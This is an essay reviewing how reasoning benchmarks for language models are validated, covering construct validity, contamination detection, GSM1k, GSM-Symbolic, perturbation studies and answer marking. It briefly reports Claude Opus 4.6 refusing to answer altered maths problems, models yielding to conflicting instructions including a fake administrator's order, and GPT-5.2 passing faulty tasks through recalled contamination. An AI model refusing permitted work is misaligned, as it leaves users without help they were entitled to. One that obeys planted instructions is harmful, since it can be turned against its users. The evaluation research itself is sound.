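Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He objects to Borsboom's account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving like someone who reasons. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. A follower of Borsboom could conclude that no reasoning test for models is valid. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" can help people describe and predict what models do,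 whether or not they name something inside the model.

Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane offer little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network of relations to other terms, as in Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Borsboom objected that such relations define few, if any, of the terms in psychology. Freiesleben suspects that this is partly because psychologists can't easily test the same people on dozens of abilities. The approach is more practical with models, because running a model on another benchmark is easy.

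Freiesleben describes a four-step procedure. First, the researcher draws up the network, for which Freiesleben suggests starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This well-supported account of human abilities has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Second, the researcher builds a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and checks that it covers the task, agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and predicts outside outcomes. Third, the researcher combines the task scores into a weighted reasoning score and checks whether it correlates with other capabilities as the network predicts. In Freiesleben's example, the score should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Fourth, if the correlations don't match the predictions, the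 researcher revises either the benchmarks or the network.

The argument against Messick and Kane holds for the claim that a model reasons, but many people who read scores have a narrower question. The company with the tax forms needs to know whether the score predicts mistakes, which an argument in Kane's style can address without a theory of reasoning. Freiesleben largely accepts this, and expects his approach to need Messick's and Kane's ideas when researchers consider the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

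Borsboom's objection that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size" is harder to answer. Larger language models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on a reasoning test and a memory test could rise together even if neither test measured what its name suggests. Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so finding them is at least a necessary condition. This gives a good reason to reject a test that lacks those correlations, but finding them is much weaker evidence that the test measures the ability.

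Experiments can provide some causal evidence without a full account of a model's internals. For example, Wei and colleagues ran a test with dots in place of the written steps, and it gives decent evidence that the content of the steps caused most of the gain from chains of thought.

The results of the procedure's last step can also be hard to interpret. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. This could mean that the reasoning test is bad, or that reasoning in models doesn't depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature, but he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changing before it fits models.

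### A trial on commonsense benchmarks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested expected relations of this kind by running 23 openly available models on four commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that should draw on the same abilities. These tasks include False Beliefs, which is about what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, which is about whether a sequence of physical actions is plausible.

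If the benchmarks' labels are accurate, Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, should predict the social tasks best, and Physical IQA should predict the physical ones best. Gevers and Daelemans found little sign of this. Across all pairs of benchmarks and tasks, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own domain than with those from other domains, though the physical tasks came closest to the expected pattern.

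They also checked whether the benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general quality. After they controlled for each model's size, family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, none of the correlations between the commonsense benchmarks and the eight tasks remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. In a separate analysis, commonsense scores did help predict how models from an unseen family would do on False Beliefs and TRIP.

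The benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. On average, the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on one of the eight tasks had at most about one model in common. A typical model's rank differed by six places between the two.

The study included repaired versions of all four benchmarks, in which researchers had removed faulty items or reworded the questions. Three of the four repairs left the ranking of models largely unchanged, much as happened with Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. None of the repaired versions predicted the other tasks consistently better than the originals, and WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had themselves helped to make, predicted one task much worse. WinoGrande's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on False Beliefs, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat's. Fixing a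 benchmark's items evidently doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

Some of the weak results may be due to noise, since the smallest of the eight tasks had only 31 items. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not hold for the best current models.

### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark makers do any of this work. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened these for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining papers, kept 445 and filled in a questionnaire about each one. The questionnaire covered how the makers defined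 the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| The claimed ability is reasoning | 18.5% |
| The makers define the ability | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Convenience sampling, at least in part | 39.3% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
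| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Reasoning was well ahead of alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%). Based on the two rows on definitions, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Without one, it is hard to begin assessing content validity, because nobody can tell which parts of the ability a benchmark leaves out.

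Convenience sampling means using data because they are easy to get. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part, for a total of 39.3%. Their recommendations mention only the 27.0%, which may already include the 12.3%. If it does, the total in the table is too high.

As the row on statistical tests shows, five out of six papers gave no estimate of how much of the difference between two models might be due to chance. Such an estimate matters for any claim that one model reasons better than another.

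Many of these figures rest on judgement, and the reviewers' agreement was modest. Two reviewers independently answered the questionnaire for a random sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524. Kappa is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Other reviewers might have produced a noticeably different figure for how many definitions are contested, though it is presumably easier to settle whether a benchmark uses exact match.

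The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks released in other ways, such as FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

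Bean and colleagues try these out on GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its makers stated what they were testing, wrote new questions and compared models over several runs. They also noticed that arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning, and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead have models submit an expression such as 6 × 15 − 72 − 7 for a program to evaluate, so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect the score. They would also reword questions to see whether models still solve them, and find out how much of the difficulty comes from reading and how much from logic. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that its makers needed a clearer argument that solving its math problems shows logical reasoning.

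### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks borrow questions from human exams, which teachers and employers have long trusted. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this trust depends on people misunderstanding a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, and the same questions could miss it.

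Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that anyone with an interpretation in *H* who answers them all correctly must hold *c*. A good exam consists of keystones. A model has what they call *potemkin understanding* if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from *c* on some other example.

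A test made for people is therefore valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. It is also valid under the weaker condition that models have no misunderstandings of their own that would still let them answer the keystone questions correctly. If models do have such misunderstandings, a high score still predicts performance, but only on similar questions. For example, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same exam.

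To find out whether potemkins exist, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit existing ones. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

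The potemkin rate is how often a model answers wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is on a scale where 1 means guessing, so 0.55 corresponds to about 28% wrong answers. For generation and editing, 0.40 means 40% wrong answers.

The team also tested whether models agree with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. On the same kind of scale, the average inconsistency was 0.22, or about 11% of cases. In another automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded their own answers. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The average rate in this test was 0.62, meaning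 about 31% of the verdicts were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also fail to notice a wrong answer.

The argument about exams is convincing, but the experiment supports it less strongly than its results appear to, because people also define things correctly and then misapply them. A psychology student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post is an example of it. To show that the models' mistakes are ones people wouldn't make, Mancoridis and colleagues would have needed to give people the same tasks. They relied instead on examples of mistakes that seemed inhuman to them.

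A single correct definition is also weak evidence that a model understands a concept. The researchers responded by simulating a stricter test, which required the model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would do that for only about 60% of concepts.

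The two automated measures don't agree either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most when judging their own examples (0.61 and 0.64), yet they had two of the three lowest rates in the test with new questions (0.36 and 0.46). If both measures captured how well a model understands concepts, they should at least rank the models similarly.

All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably do much better on these tasks. But the underlying worry remains, because even the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 were less reliable across related prompts than on single attempts. The argument is also a problem for Freiesleben, because starting from a network of human abilities makes sense only if models' abilities are related to each other in roughly the way people's are.

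### Ranking models without measuring the ability

Benchmarks have so many flaws that it is puzzling they have been useful at all. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) examines why they worked, and an earlier essay with the same title, published by his institute, gives the core of his answer. He accepts the usual criticisms. A test set should in theory stay locked away, because developers who keep tuning their models against the same questions will end up fitting its quirks, but researchers put test sets online and competed on them for years.

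Hardt's explanation is that model rankings hold up under this treatment even though scores don't. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Models' accuracy on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other image collections, but their ranking mostly does. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to be as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping the same size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stable rankings are enough to drive progress, because a developer mostly needs to know whether a new method beats the old one.

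Rankings can also be correct when some labels are wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group, reports that with unreliable annotators it is best to collect just one label per item, presumably because the effort is better spent on labeling more items.

Language models broke this pattern because their developers train them on different and often secret collections of text, so some models have seen far more material like the test than others. Hardt compares these models to students who have crammed for an exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such preparation may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

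Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. It was only slightly higher, at 0.55, between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. When the team trained every model on the same practice questions before each test, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of pairs, and the figure for mathematics rose to 0.84.

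So benchmarks may be repairable, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. However, testing after extra training shows how good a model could become, while most users want to know how good it is now. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to ordinary testing. The largest models they tested had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the result holds for leading models.

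A ranking that is similar across all benchmarks may also be weak evidence of the ability in a benchmark's name. After the extra training, the commonsense benchmarks agreed slightly better with the question-answering benchmarks (0.81) than with each other (0.76). They seem to have ranked models by some broad strength that helps on nearly every test. That makes them good for picking the better model, but they lack discriminant validity because nothing in the ranking is specific to common sense.

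In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul argues that rankings need only reliability, meaning consistent results, while claims about capabilities need validity, meaning that the test measures the capability in question. When he compared models on more than 264,000 paraphrased questions, the rankings hardly changed. But the top score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

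Paul's rule puts slightly too much weight on rankings. Reliability guarantees only that the same test will produce the same order again, and the initial rankings that Zhang and colleagues obtained on one benchmark often didn't hold on another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which estimates how consistently benchmarks rank AI agents, warns that even a consistent ranking may not correspond to underlying capability.

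A developer choosing between two versions of a model can often accept this, as long as the version that does better on the test is also better elsewhere. It's a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model can reason about unfamiliar things. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, models at the top of the ARC-AGI-2 ranking failed almost completely on its puzzles, which people could solve, and their ranking hadn't predicted this. Newer models have since closed much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

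## Is the model reasoning or recalling?

A high score may not carry over to unfamiliar problems if the model saw the test during training, because it may be repeating answers instead of working them out.

Contamination inflates scores most when the test is hard for the model. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *k* of the items and can solve a share *r* of the others, and that the remembered items are neither easier nor harder than the rest. It scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*, but would score only *r* on new items of the same difficulty, so its score is too high by *k*(1 − *r*). A model that remembers half the answers and can solve 60% of new items scores 80%, which is 20 points too high. If it could solve 96% of new items, it would score 98%, which is only 2 points too high.

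### How items get into training data

Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. The most obvious risk is that this text includes a verbatim copy of the benchmark with its answers. It may also include pages that discuss the problems, because people post worked solutions after a competition and programmers describe a bug and its fix in release notes.

A paraphrase can keep the whole problem and almost none of the wording. The bakery problem, for instance, could turn into this:

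> A bakery bakes six trays of 15 rolls each. By noon it has sold four fifths of the rolls, and it gives 7 of the rest to a shelter. How many remain?

This version shares at most five consecutive words with the original ("to a shelter. How many"), and a French translation would share little more than the numerals. But a model trained on either version with its solution would have an advantage on the original.

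A score can also rise even if no test item is in the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers may collect training problems that resemble a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model does best on it.

### How researchers detect contamination

Developers commonly search their training text for runs of words that also occur in a test, and delete what they find. This catches verbatim copies but misses most paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can rarely do this search, since most companies keep their training data secret. A match also doesn't prove that the score is inflated. The public training data for Llemma, a family of mathematical models, contains a few GSM8K problems, yet Zhang, Da and colleagues found that the models did about as well on new problems.

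Another method is to give the model part of an item and ask for the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. In the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the human-written fix from only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

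Long exact matches like these are strong evidence of recall, because nobody would guess them. Shorter matches are less clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and GPT-5.2 described a fix that stops early in that case. A good programmer could have guessed most of this, although the model also correctly said that the real fix covered missing passwords. The method also misses items that a model has learned from but can't recite.

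A gentler version measures how predictable the model finds the text of a test:

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token *xᵢ* based on the tokens before it, and *c* is the number of characters. A value closer to zero means the model predicts the text better, possibly because the text was in its training data. But formulaic text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it.

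Researchers can also compare scores on old and new items without examining the training data. This method can detect paraphrases, translations and indirect preparation, as long as the two sets are equally difficult. However, by the formula above, if *r* is close to 1, the gap is close to zero no matter how much the model has memorized.

### GSM1k, a new twin of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI made the most careful comparison of this kind. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 survived a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 survived a final audit. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, leaving the 1,205 problems that make up GSM1k.

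Three checks suggest that GSM1k is a good match for GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. The formula above predicts this drop if Phi-2 remembered roughly an eighth of GSM8K and worked out the rest as usual.

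Memorization of GSM8K's text explains only part of the drop. Across models, how well a model predicted the text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of its drop. One of the models with the largest drops predicted the text fairly poorly. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solution steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

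The leading models may have had no gap because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to keep GSM8K out of only its largest model's training data. This is reasonable, but it means GSM1k can show only that those models' scores didn't depend on having seen GSM8K, not whether they had seen it.

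### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They also made some problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10.

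A last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

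| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate the steps in their training data. The results from their three kinds of change support this hypothesis to very different degrees.

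The drops in score when names and numbers change are weak evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but with so few questions, chance could move a score of 90% by about 6 points either way. They concede that the drops aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using a statistical model that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight. For five of these, the effect disappeared with each of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed half of the significant effects that remained.

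The larger numbers also weaken the seemingly best argument for a real drop, that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical new set. All the models took the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants, whether or not it remembered anything. But a non-significant result from 100 templates doesn't rule out a modest effect, and Długosz and colleagues didn't test proprietary models or problems with irrelevant remarks.

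The drops in accuracy when conditions are added are weak evidence of recall, because longer problems are harder for any solver. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete four steps 81% of the time and six steps 74% of the time. But the accuracy of some smaller models fell much further, which suggests that their skills were shallow.

The best evidence in the paper is the effect of the irrelevant remarks, which lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt didn't help some models, though it helped some weaker ones considerably. Some of the remarks would confuse people too. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the answer in the key, but a pupil might reasonably assume that the examiner mentioned it for a reason.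 Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, so it's unclear how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

### Altered problems and newer models

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) created 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. Most of the changes don't affect the correct answer. These are paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions, each in up to five strengths. A model's "collapse point" is the lowest strength at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. For a model that scores 95% on the originals, that threshold is 76%.

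Golsefid tested two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger models performed well despite paraphrases, typing errors and formatting changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also performed well when irrelevant sentences or padding were added, while GPT-4o-mini's performance dropped sharply. All four models' performance dropped sharply when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's order.

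All four also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, such as a bakery that sells more rolls than it bakes. They tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem, although they were good at noticing missing information. Neither this weakness nor the one with conflicting instructions looks much like recall, because these questions test whom a model obeys and whether it questions what it's told.

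*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies the idea to harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which are public and therefore at risk of contamination. It reports that models generally coped when 13 kinds of alteration changed only the meaning-bearing words. Open-weight models did much worse when the alterations scrambled the text or encoded it visually, and some, including Qwen3, fell to 0% on certain versions. Most leading proprietary models held up, though Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer. A model that fails on scrambled text may be unable to read it, so the good results on reworded problems are better evidence about recall than the bad results on scrambled ones.

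The accuracy drops seen in early tests have mostly shrunk. The leading models of 2024 had little trouble with new problems in the style of GSM8K, or with new names and numbers. Extra conditions barely affected o1-preview, and irrelevant sentences no longer misled the best model in Golsefid's test. Small open-weight models still struggle with many of these changes. The reasoning models of 2025 still had trouble with conflicting instructions and impossible premises, but these tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

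### Invented languages

Altered problems still resemble their originals, so Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to get further from the training data in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages and asked models to write in them without any examples. The title refers to the view that language models only combine familiar sequences of words. Relying on familiar sequences should produce errors when the correct output looks unlike any normal text.

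The team used GPT-4o, Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 without instruction training. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven sets of rules, which fall into three families.

In the story tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. One version presented these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and instructed the model to write a story in it. A control version included the same list but instructed the model to write an ordinary English story. Rare pairs made up a median of 57% of GPT-4o's letter pairs in the new-language stories and 0.2% in the English ones, so GPT-4o wasn't just repeating pairs from the prompt. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two versions.

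Other tasks required a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb. When the instructions added that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs.

The translation tasks were the hardest, with about 15 or more rules at once. In one, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second, so copying them would get every tense wrong. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. In an even harder task, the answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen3 occasionally matched the key exactly.

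To look for contamination, the team searched eight public training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. Only one phrase turned up, and it appeared in unrelated contexts. The search couldn't cover GPT-4o's secret training data, but the tasks are so odd that recall probably doesn't explain the successes.

The models that Zimmerman and colleagues tested, or close relatives, do very well on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, and Llama 3 scored 93% on the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Zimmerman and colleagues also argue that if such models struggle with invented languages, these benchmarks probably have weak construct validity. They reject the reply that their tasks test a different skill, because they see working with abstract meaning as a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning.

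That reply deserves more weight than they give it. To translate into digits and punctuation, a model must keep track of about 17 arbitrary rules and write spellings that its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks into unusually many pieces. Someone could be excellent at arithmetic and still fail at this, and the study has no human baseline. The study's own results also support the reply, since the best predictor of difficulty was whether the answer avoided normal English forms. Writing a story in rare letter pairs has one main rule, yet most models did worse on it than on the verb tasks, which have two or three.

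So the failures are poor evidence that GSM8K scores come from recall. The successes are better evidence, and they suggest that recall alone doesn't explain what models do. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown abstraction, not reasoning.

### Keeping a test fresh

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, shows how a public test can become less useful over time. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks from public code, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed had also found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved problems without recalling the answers could hardly have scored much above 84%.

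Contamination had also begun to help models pass faulty tasks. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the setting. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well.

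Keeping the test items private helps prevent models from memorizing them. Zhang, Da and colleagues held back GSM1k and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. But to test a proprietary model, they had to send the questions to its developer's servers, so they kept some problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, as with FrontierMath's private problems, because outsiders can't check the answer key.

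Anyone can inspect a newly released exam, but it is uncontaminated only for models whose training ended before its release. It may also be easier or harder than last year's exam, and it can reuse old ideas.

A program can generate endless variants of a question by changing its numbers, so each variant can be used once and discarded. According to Zhang, Da and colleagues, a 2024 study that generated variants of questions in the MATH benchmark found signs of substantial contamination, even in leading models. But a model that has memorised the method for a template will solve every version. GSM-Symbolic also shows that variants can easily end up harder than the originals by accident.

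A neutral third party can hold the data instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, launched a programme for this in July 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers submit their models. NIST runs the models in an isolated environment without giving developers the data, scores every model on the same metric, and publishes the results with the developers' names.

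This is probably the best protection against contamination, but it is currently of little use for studying reasoning because the first three tasks are all image analysis: reading measurements from quantum devices, checking genetic variants and recognising emergencies. Participation is also voluntary, as Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) notes, and companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models. Blind data also can't guarantee construct validity, because a test can be kept secret and still be badly designed.

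### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence against the recall explanation is that models have solved problems with no known solution. An OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem in 2026, and models found two of a possible 68 proofs in FrontierMath Erdős. Training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist yet. Curators sometimes overlook an old proof, but that is unlikely to explain every such result.

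Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, and these proofs meet that definition. The models draw on techniques from their training data, much as mathematicians draw on techniques they have learned. This could still be called pattern matching, but if pattern matching can produce a correct proof of something new, the term no longer distinguishes it from reasoning.

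So at least some models can reason, in mathematics and with a large enough budget. We can't infer from this how a different model got its score, or whether the same model reasons equally well about chemistry or everyday life. Solving two problems out of 68 is also weak evidence of how reliably it reasons.

Even for the model that found the proof, a score on a public benchmark doesn't show how much it reasoned and how much it recalled. It could score 90% by working out 90% of the items and remembering none, by remembering half and solving 80% of the rest, or by remembering three quarters and solving 60% of the rest. A model that can reason may still recall an answer when one is available, much as the agents in OpenFrontiers mostly looked up published solutions when they had web access.

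## How does a machine mark an answer, and what can it miss?

Most benchmarks mark only a model's final answer, because a program has to mark thousands of responses and final answers are much easier to compare than arguments. Reading the whole solution gives a better chance of telling whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or recalled it.

Even final answers can be hard to compare, since "11", "eleven" and "18 less 7" are the same number. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) use the name "Key Problem" for the general difficulty of recognising when differently worded answers mean the same thing. The best tools for this are language models, which are what the benchmark is supposed to test. The model marking an answer may therefore misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote it. Testers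 can avoid this circularity by restricting answers to forms that an ordinary program can check, or by paying people to mark. Otherwise they have to use a model as the marker and find out how reliable its marks are.

### Answers that an ordinary program can check

Multiple-choice answers require the least judgement to mark, because the program only compares a letter with the answer key. Suppose the bakery problem came with the options 11, 18, 72 and 83. A model that wrongly calculates 12 and picks 11 because it is the nearest option still earns full marks.

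Exact match needs no multiple-choice options, but the mark depends on where the program looks for the answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the reasoning model QwQ was asked to find every positive integer *k* for which a certain expression is always a whole number. QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, but put only 2 in the box that models learn to use for final answers. A program that reads the box would mark this wrong, even though the right answer is in the text above it.

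For algebra, a program can test for symbolic equivalence, which means checking whether two expressions are equal, so that (*x* + 1)² matches *x*² + 2*x* + 1. This test fails when a question has several correct answers that aren't equal. If the task is to find a function whose derivative is sin 2*x*, and the answer key gives sin² *x*, then −cos² *x* is also correct. The two differ by 1, so a checker that subtracts one from the other and looks for zero rejects the response.

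When the answer is a computer program, the marker can run it on test cases, but these can miss errors. Suppose a function meant to return the largest number in a list starts with 0 as the largest value so far and replaces it whenever it finds something larger. It passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, but for −5, −2 and −9 it returns 0 instead of −2. Tests can also be too strict, as in the SWE-bench task whose hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for.

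### What a Lean check settles

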